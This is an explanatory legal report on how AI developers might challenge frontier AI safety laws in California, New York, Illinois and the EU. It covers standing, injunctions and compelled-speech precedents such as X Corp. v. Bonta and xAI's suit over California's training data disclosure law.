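# How AI developers challenge government safety restrictions in court and through trade and investment law

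## Government safety rules for AI and the ways to challenge them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Their developers long worked under voluntary safety commitments. Since 2025, binding duties have begun to apply in the European Union and California, and they will begin to apply in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to a regulator and, in Illinois from 2028, allow outside audits.

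Most of these rules are precautionary, meaning that they restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the possible harm is serious. They impose definite costs on companies now to prevent harm that may never occur, which gives those companies a reason to challenge them in court. Tobacco companies, social media platforms, telecoms suppliers and, recently, AI developers have all gone to court or arbitration over comparable restrictions. They relied on free speech law, administrative law, EU law and investment treaties, among other grounds, with mixed results. A rule can also lose much of its force long before a final judgment.

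### The frontier laws of three US states and the EU

California acted first among the states when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a bill tracker's copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year.

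Catastrophic risk, the central concept, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

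A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company measures and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft and decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. At each release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why.

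The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred model releases that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor signed it that December but negotiated a replacement text, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such bar and closely follows California's definitions and duties. It adds that a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement on file, naming its main owners and contacts, and pays its share of the regulator's costs.

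The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies that filing condition and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the framework and transparency duties and sees the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the review to take place on its own premises and restrict copying. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

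The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers smaller models than the American rules do. Article 53 requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has capabilities that create "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

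| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", for models with systemic risk |
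| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a large developer also violates the law if it departs from its own published framework, so the duty to publish limits its conduct too.

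### No developer lawsuit yet over the state acts

As far as public reporting shows, no developer had sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in mid-November that New York had opened registration and was hiring an enforcement team, and mentioned no legal challenge. A suit could come soon, since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over California's training data law just as that law took effect, and two of the three frontier acts start on 1 January.

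Part of the explanation is that the acts require things the leading developers already did. The findings in SB 53 acknowledge this, and a California State Assembly bill analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Developers also have a political alternative to suing. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines, would write the three state acts into federal law and then bar the states from acting. This is a form of preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law. The federal government has also actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and the Justice Department joined xAI against Colorado's AI Act.

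Two other recent suits fall outside the subject because neither contests a government rule. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) covers a suit that nonprofits filed in November 2026 to freeze the development of new models, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September 2026 antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown. In California's suit against OpenAI, the government is suing the developer rather than the reverse. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

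### Four kinds of restriction

There is no ruling on the frontier acts, so the evidence has to come from comparable rules. It helps to sort these by what they require of a company.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information or report it to a regulator, as with SB 53's transparency report. A design or output rule governs how a developer must build a model or what the model may produce. One example is Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (software that makes fake nude images of real people), which xAI is fighting. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* reports that earlier California proposals also contained a design rule, a mandatory "kill switch" for certain AI, but the legislature passed weaker requirements. An audit duty requires a developer to let an outside body examine its models or its compliance, as Illinois will from 2028. A release restriction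 is an order, licence or ban that stops or limits access to a model. The clearest case so far is the federal order of June 2026 that cut off access to two Anthropic models.

Real statutes mix these kinds of rules. In New York, a large developer may not operate a frontier model until it has filed a short disclosure statement, so on paper the disclosure rule is also a release restriction. In practice, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois's audit duty includes a disclosure duty, because the developer has to publish an outsider's findings about its shortcomings. A challenger will describe a provision in whichever way suits its claim, and much of the argument in court is about that description.

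### What a challenger needs

A challenger must first have standing, the right to bring the case. In a US federal court, *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the rule causes and a ruling could remedy. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a challenger can sue before breaking the law if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and it faces a credible threat of enforcement. A large frontier developer should easily meet these requirements, since the acts expressly cover that category of developer and set penalties in the millions. A start-up whose models stay far below 10²⁶ operations probably would not. Trade associations can sue on behalf of members that would have standing themselves.

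The second requirement is a legal ground. A company challenging a state law usually relies on the First Amendment, preemption or the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars US states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which makes a dormant Commerce Clause claim harder but still possible. A company challenging a federal agency would typically argue that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily.

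A company must also decide how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general, not just as applied to one company. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which requires a challenger in a speech case to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The severability clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a further obstacle, because they keep the rest of the statute in force if a court strikes down one part. A developer might well defeat the requirement to publish risk summaries and still have to file incident reports.

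The Eleventh Amendment shields states from most suits in federal court, so a challenger instead sues the official who enforces the law, normally the state's attorney general. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Appeals go to the Ninth Circuit for California, the Second for New York and the Seventh for Illinois, and these courts could rule differently on nearly identical acts. A company can also wait until the state sues and argue in its defence that the law is invalid, but it risks penalties if it loses.

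The remedy is usually a declaration that the rule is invalid, an injunction against enforcing it, or both. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts can generally protect only the parties before them, so if one developer won an injunction, its competitors would still have to follow the rule. This limit matters less for AI than it might in other industries, because few companies pass both the computing and the revenue thresholds, and one association suit could cover most of them.

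### Preliminary injunctions

A full trial and appeal can take years, so a challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a rule for some or all parties while the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. The last two requirements merge when the government is the defendant. The Ninth Circuit will also accept "serious questions" on the merits, short of a likely win, if the hardships tip sharply towards the challenger and it meets the irreparable harm and public interest requirements.

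Speech claims have an advantage when a developer seeks a preliminary injunction, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm, a principle from *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). A developer that shows a likely speech violation has therefore usually shown most of what it needs for the injunction, whereas a developer that objects to compliance costs has to prove that money could not repair the damage later.

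For frontier models, the temporary order may matter more than the final ruling, because transparency reports are due at each release. If a developer releases a new model every four months and a court suspends the duty for 16 months, four models reach the public without a report, and they may be obsolete by the time the state wins. Suspending the Illinois audit duty for a year would likewise mean that one whole audit is missed. These periods are realistic. In xAI's case against the training data law, the appeal over the preliminary injunction alone was still open in June 2026, about five months after the law took effect. A developer that loses at this stage has to publish while the case continues, and a later victory cannot undo what its competitors have learned.

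### The US speech tests

When a government orders a company to publish information about its products, it compels speech, so the First Amendment applies. How much the government has to prove depends on which test the judge selects. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) set out three tests for compelled speech. A fourth test, rational basis, applies to ordinary economic regulation.

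- Strict scrutiny is the default for rules that dictate what a speaker must say. The government must show that the rule is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". If a less restrictive measure would work as well, the rule fails, and laws rarely survive.
- The Central Hudson test, from a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertising, covers commercial speech. The court first checks that the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. The government must then show a substantial interest, a rule that directly advances it, and a rule no more extensive than necessary.
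- The Zauderer test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, covers required commercial disclosures. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the duty must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that reach this test survive it.
- Under rational basis review a rule stands if it has a rational connection to any legitimate government interest. The burden lies on the challenger, who must rule out every conceivable justification, including ones the legislature never mentioned. To get this test for a disclosure duty, the government would have to persuade the court that the rule governs conduct and touches speech only incidentally.

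The standard of review depends first on whether the required speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising, but courts disagree about what else counts. If the speech is not commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny. If it is, some judges treat Zauderer as the general rule for required disclosures, others treat it as an exception to Central Hudson, and a minority would limit it to correcting deceptive advertising.

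The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. A year later the Ninth Circuit still upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones, reasoning that a scientific disagreement was not a heated political one. But later panels of the same court ruled against required cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount. Experts disagree at least as sharply about catastrophic risk from AI.

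The simplest duty in the three state acts is to publish a new model's intended uses at release. It easily passes rational basis review, since telling the public what a product is for is a legitimate aim. It very probably passes under Zauderer too, because the developer is reporting its own plans, nobody disputes them, and it can comply by adding a line to the technical document that most developers already publish with a new model.

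The duty to list a model's intended uses is harder to defend under Central Hudson, because the state must identify the interest it advances. The link is direct if that interest is helping customers compare models, but weak if it is preventing mass casualties, since a list of intended uses does little to stop anyone from building a weapon. Under strict scrutiny, the duty would probably be struck down even though the required statement is harmless. It barely serves the compelling interest in preventing mass casualties, and the interest it does serve, informing customers, is unlikely to count as compelling. The state could also collect the information and publish it itself.

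The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge at every stage. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, and an estimate of how likely a model is to help a terrorist is hard to present as plain fact. California would answer that the developer is only summarising assessments it made under its own framework, using thresholds it chose. A challenger would reply that the statute defines what counts as catastrophic and requires the company to discuss its product in those terms.

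### Routes outside the US courts

In the EU, a developer can bring an annulment action, which asks the EU courts to strike down an act of an EU institution, such as a Commission decision to fine the developer. It can contest a national measure in that country's courts, which may refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. If a rule favours a competitor, the developer can complain to the Commission of state aid, a selective advantage that a member state gives a business from state resources and that distorts competition and trade. Only governments can bring disputes at the World Trade Organization, so a company has to persuade its own government to challenge the rule there as an unlawful barrier to trade. In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor can itself claim compensation from a state under a treaty, but tribunals usually award money and leave the rule in place.

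## Earlier challenges to California's corporate reporting laws

The frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois are mainly disclosure laws. The rulings closest to them concern older California laws that required companies to report on their products, content rules or emissions. Most come from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions would bind a trial judge hearing a challenge to SB 53. Businesses have won most of the leading cases since 2018, although the latest ruling, in November 2026, partly favored each side.

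### Warnings about disputed harms

In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 case on crisis pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court narrowed the lenient Zauderer test. California had required licensed clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion. The Court objected that abortion was a controversial subject and that the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own.

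The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose, in up to 13 languages, that they had no medical licence, even though this was a plain fact about the centres themselves. It found the notice unduly burdensome and said that California had shown only a hypothetical harm. Any precautionary disclosure rule may face this second objection. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

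The Ninth Circuit at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. In 2019 the court upheld the requirement because the guidelines existed and the notice described them accurately, regardless of what scientists thought of the danger. But in 2020 a trial judge held that federal law preempted the notice requirement.

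California had less success defending its cancer warnings. Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list. One is acrylamide, which forms when starchy food browns. The standard warning was that the chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer". In 2022 the Ninth Circuit decided that ordinary readers would take this to mean that acrylamide in food causes cancer in people, a claim that scientists dispute. The court kept in place an order barring new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings.

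*NAWG v. Bonta* (2023) concerned cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international cancer agency had classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California proposed several warnings, including one that set out both positions. Because the agencies disagreed, the Ninth Circuit applied the intermediate test. The warnings failed it because California had less burdensome ways to spread its message. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, arguing that a case about access to abortion was a poor guide to product warnings and that the trial court should have examined the newest warning before the Ninth Circuit ruled on it.

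After these rulings, a company that can cite reputable scientists who dispute a warning has a good chance of persuading the court not to apply the lenient test.

### X Corp. and content moderation reports

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the terms defined certain categories of content and include any definitions. The categories were racism and hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution.

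The company also had to describe any policies on those categories and give statistics for each. These included how many posts it had flagged, how many it had removed, how many people had seen them and how many users had appealed successfully. A company that left out or misstated required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the law only made companies identify their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Smith explained that, apart from proposals for a transaction, the court had treated speech as commercial only when it communicated the terms of an actual or possible deal, as sales pitches, contract negotiations and product warnings do. Terms of service might qualify, but a company's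 opinions about those terms and its reasons for them do not. In the panel's view, a company that reports how it defines hate speech is taking a position on a fiercely debated question, even if the definition already appears in its policy.

California replied that it wanted only transparency about a product. Smith answered, "transparency into what?" He imagined a law requiring platforms to disclose their managers' political affiliations, which some customers would find useful in choosing a platform. If usefulness to customers were enough to make speech commercial, the state could compel that disclosure under a lenient test too.

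The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reporting requirement could survive it. The panel described two milder alternatives: a company could disclose whether it moderates certain categories of content without defining them, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The judges declined to say whether either would be constitutional.

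They also did not rule on the duties to report the current terms, any changes to them, how automated moderation works and how the company responds to users' complaints. None of these duties refers to a particular category of content. X had not appealed over the duty to post its terms publicly. California settled the case in February 2025 and gave up the category provisions, while the rest of the law stayed in force.

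### NetChoice and the children's design code

Less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, the same three judges had ruled on a related California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022. The act covers online services that children are likely to use. Before launching a new service or feature, a business had to assess in writing whether its design could harm children, for example by exposing them to harmful content through an algorithm. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce each risk before children got access, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to stop the law.

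The court objected to the kind of hazard this duty requires businesses to find and fix, though on its face the duty resembles an ordinary product safety rule. A business cannot judge whether content is harmful to children without forming an opinion about lawful speech, and its plan to reduce the risk will often mean hiding or removing that speech. The think tank AEI quotes the court's conclusion that the duty "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The court applied strict scrutiny because the duty compelled businesses to speak and put pressure on what other people could say.

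California pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but the judges saw no reason why that would allow the state to make businesses write them. The requirement failed because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws. The court left open whether a state could make companies measure and report other kinds of risk, and the catastrophic risks in SB 53 are mostly physical.

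The August 2024 ruling blocked the assessment duty but lifted the injunction on most of the rest of the Act and sent the case back to the trial court. In March 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole Act again, finding that the Act's definition of covered services depended on their content. California appealed, and a new panel heard the case on 14 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California’s Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

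### Facial challenges after Moody

The injunction against the rest of the design code was vacated because of *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. In that case, NetChoice had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limit how platforms moderate posts. The lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and YouTube. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces and other services, for which the First Amendment analysis could differ. A party bringing a facial challenge must now establish everything the law covers before a court weighs its invalid applications against its valid ones.

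*Moody* has helped states defend rules on how platforms operate. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of another law, which restricts personalized feeds for minors, partly because the law's effect on speech varies from one platform's feed to another's. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle had found the state's law unconstitutional in 2021. According to Masnick (2026), in June 2026 Hinkle called the law "literally impossible" to obey but refused to rule for either side without a trial. *Moody* had thus delayed the challengers by years, even though the judge largely agreed with them.

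*Moody*'s limits on facial challenges give reporting duties much less protection, because every company must answer the same questions. The *X Corp.* panel allowed a facial challenge for this reason. Even a platform with no definition of hate speech would have had to report that it had none, and the panel expected the public to criticize such a platform for moderating too little. The facial challenge to the design code's assessment duty succeeded for the same reason.

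### The climate disclosure appeal

The two 2024 rulings left it unclear how much corporate reporting still counted as commercial speech. In August 2025 another Ninth Circuit panel interpreted the category fairly broadly in a case about an Oregon drug-pricing law. It treated the required reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on sale. The reports required by California's two climate disclosure laws, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, were harder to classify.

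The Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. The Climate-Related Financial Risk Act (SB 261) requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that, by the court's estimate, about 1,971 companies must disclose their emissions and about 2,675 must publish financial risk reports.

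The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261 in January 2024. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law, finding that both regulated commercial speech. The groups appealed and, with the first SB 261 reports due on 1 January 2026, asked the Supreme Court for an emergency order. On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. Its one-page order gave no reasons, O'Melveny noted. The groups then withdrew their Supreme Court application, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

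The order protected only the groups' members, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* explains. But the California Air Resources Board, which enforces both laws, soon announced that it would not enforce the January deadline against anyone.

At the hearing on 9 January 2026, the challengers argued that SB 261 forced companies to publish opinions and predictions about climate risk, whether or not any transaction was taking place. California answered that a company only had to report whether and how it assessed the risk, and did not have to adopt the state's view, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen worried that the law was vague and might intrude on companies' political views. She also asked how the reports differed from the risk disclosures that federal securities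 law already requires. California conceded that the information was "quite similar", according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026).

Nguyen's majority opinion of 9 November 2026 split the laws into three parts and decided only which claims were likely to succeed.

| | SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | SB 253, Scope 3 | SB 261 |
|---|---|---|---|
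| Subject of the report | The company's own emissions and its purchased energy | Emissions of third parties | Climate-related financial risk |
| First reports due | 10 November 2026 | 2027 | 1 January 2026, before the suspension |
| Kind of speech | Commercial | Noncommercial | Noncommercial |
| Test | Intermediate | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Result | Duty stands for now | Likely unconstitutional | Likely unconstitutional |

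The majority reasoned that Scope 1 and 2 reports were commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The law did not require companies to accept blame for climate change or endorse California's policies. The majority applied the intermediate test without deciding whether the more lenient one was available. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. A legislature regulating a new technology will rarely have such evidence that a reporting duty would work.

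The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because the reports concern other businesses' conduct. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and customers or rely on industry averages, and the majority doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the burden. It also thought the reports were too weakly linked to investors' decisions, and California had produced no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

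On SB 261, the majority objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their business plans. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework that the state had prescribed. The court suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly, although a limit on emissions would cost many companies far more than a report.

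The case went back to the trial court, which must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. WilmerHale warns that if it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could also be struck down.

### Facts, existing policies and opinions

The rulings favour duties to report facts about a company's own operations, such as the emissions from its factories. A duty to publish an existing policy also has reasonable prospects, since the *X Corp.* panel accepted that terms of service may be commercial speech. Courts are much more hostile when a company has to give its opinion on a contested harm. The distinction is sensible because an official can check an emissions figure against fuel bills, but could penalize a company for understating its climate risk only by substituting the state's forecast for the company's own.

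The distinction is hard to apply consistently, though. Under AB 587, a platform whose terms defined hate speech could have completed that part of the report by copying the definition from the terms that the law also made it post. The same sentence could then be commercial speech on the company's website and noncommercial speech in the report. The *X Corp.* panel answered that the state had chosen the categories and made companies recast their practices to fit them. But outsiders also devised Scopes 1, 2 and 3, and almost any reporting standard requires companies to sort their activities into categories that someone else chose.

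Factual reports also contain judgments. For Scope 2, a company can use the average emissions of its local power grid or those of the particular electricity it has contracted to buy, and the totals can differ widely. Federal securities law also requires public companies to describe trends and risks that may hurt them, including possible legislation. If such predictions make speech noncommercial, part of that long-established system could be challenged on the same ground. Securities filings inform people who are buying shares, whereas SB 261 also covers private companies. That difference may not matter, because the same panel upheld Scope 1 and 2 reporting for private companies and rejected the argument that California should have limited it to public ones.

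The glyphosate case also complicates the distinction, because a warning can fail as a factual disclosure even if every sentence in it is true. California's last proposed warning accurately reported what the international agency and the Environmental Protection Agency had each concluded. The court still rejected it because its overall message was that glyphosate is dangerous, which was disputed.

The outcome of these challenges seems to depend largely on how politically charged the subject is and whether the required wording implies a verdict. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested in June 2026 that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. The climate ruling only partly fits this, because the Scope 1 and 2 duties survived even though reporting high emissions can make a company look bad. Their advice to legislators not to impose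 the government's framing of a contested issue has held up better. A state can follow it by asking only for figures and existing documents, but then a company that has never assessed a risk has nothing to disclose about it.

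## xAI against California's training data law

On 29 December 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It wanted to stop Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which makes developers describe their training data in public. *xAI v. Bonta* is the nearest thing so far to a test of SB 53, because the courts must decide how the compelled speech cases apply to what an AI developer publishes about its own models. California won the first round in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

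### AB 2013 and xAI's own summary

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The duty covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again whenever a developer substantially changes one. The statute has no size threshold, as Popular AI notes, so it covers far more companies than the frontier acts do. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security, aircraft operation or national defence for federal users.

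The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a law blog's extract from the March ruling, lists twelve topics the summary must cover. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and give the types of data and the number of data points, which may be a range. It must state whether it bought or licensed the data and whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also describe any cleaning, give the dates of collection and first use, and state whether it used synthetic data. The list is a minimum, because under the statute the summary is "not limited to" these topics.

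The statute sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. He also noted that nobody had said how detailed a high-level summary must be, and much of the dispute comes from that uncertainty. A developer could mention only "public internet data", which gives away almost nothing, or list every source and its size, which could be very valuable to a rival.

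xAI posted a summary of the first sort on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It named broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. The company said that this revealed no trade secrets but that full compliance would, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also posted summaries, and neither sued. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and divides the data into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

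In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that AB 2013 compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. The company argued that customers care how a model performs and that only competitors would study its datasets. It brought the speech and property claims only as the law applied to xAI, so it avoided the analysis that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge.

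### Why Judge Bernal refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but accepted that xAI had standing. He did so because the company had published part of what the law might require and plainly did not want to publish more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

On the speech claim, Bernal treated AB 2013 as a direct disclosure requirement rather than a duty to report to the government, because it makes xAI address the public on its own website. He drew on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on Oregon drug prices. Under that ruling, PPC Land explains, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to direct disclosure requirements unless the speech is commercial.

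Courts usually identify commercial speech by asking whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A compulsory summary fits these criteria poorly, since a developer publishes it only to comply with the law. Bernal relied instead on a broader idea in *Stolfi*, that speech can be commercial if it informs the parties to an actual or possible transaction about that transaction. People could use the summaries to compare AI models before choosing one. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers.

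xAI replied that the law had a political aim. It quoted a phrase from the legislative record about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that California wanted to change what Grok says by exposing what went into it. Bernal found that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute aimed at a model's outputs. Had he believed xAI on this point, he would have had good reason to treat the summary like the hate speech reports in *X Corp.*

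Bernal still had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test anyway, because the Supreme Court has made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 has little to do with advertising. This reasoning is open to doubt, because the Ninth Circuit had used *Zauderer* to uphold Berkeley's notice about phone radiation, which did not correct any misleading advertisement either.

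Under Central Hudson, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Bernal said xAI's argument that details of training data are useless to consumers "strains credulity". But consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and he allowed that evidence might yet show that high-level summaries help few people choose a model or that California required more disclosure than necessary. He refused a preliminary injunction, which requires a likelihood of success, because xAI had shown only "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

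### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose the company's research data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law guaranteed confidentiality. The company had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality for data submitted before or after those years.

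xAI argued that AB 2013 takes its property in two ways. Publication destroys a secret completely, which the company compared to a physical seizure. It also argued that the law upsets the expectations on which it had invested, a claim that courts assess by weighing the economic harm and the nature of the government's action as well. The timing helps xAI here, since the law covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it, as Sokhansanj points out. The company also cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Defenders of AB 2013 like to compare it to an ingredient label, and *Reilly* shows that an ingredient list can itself be a protected secret.

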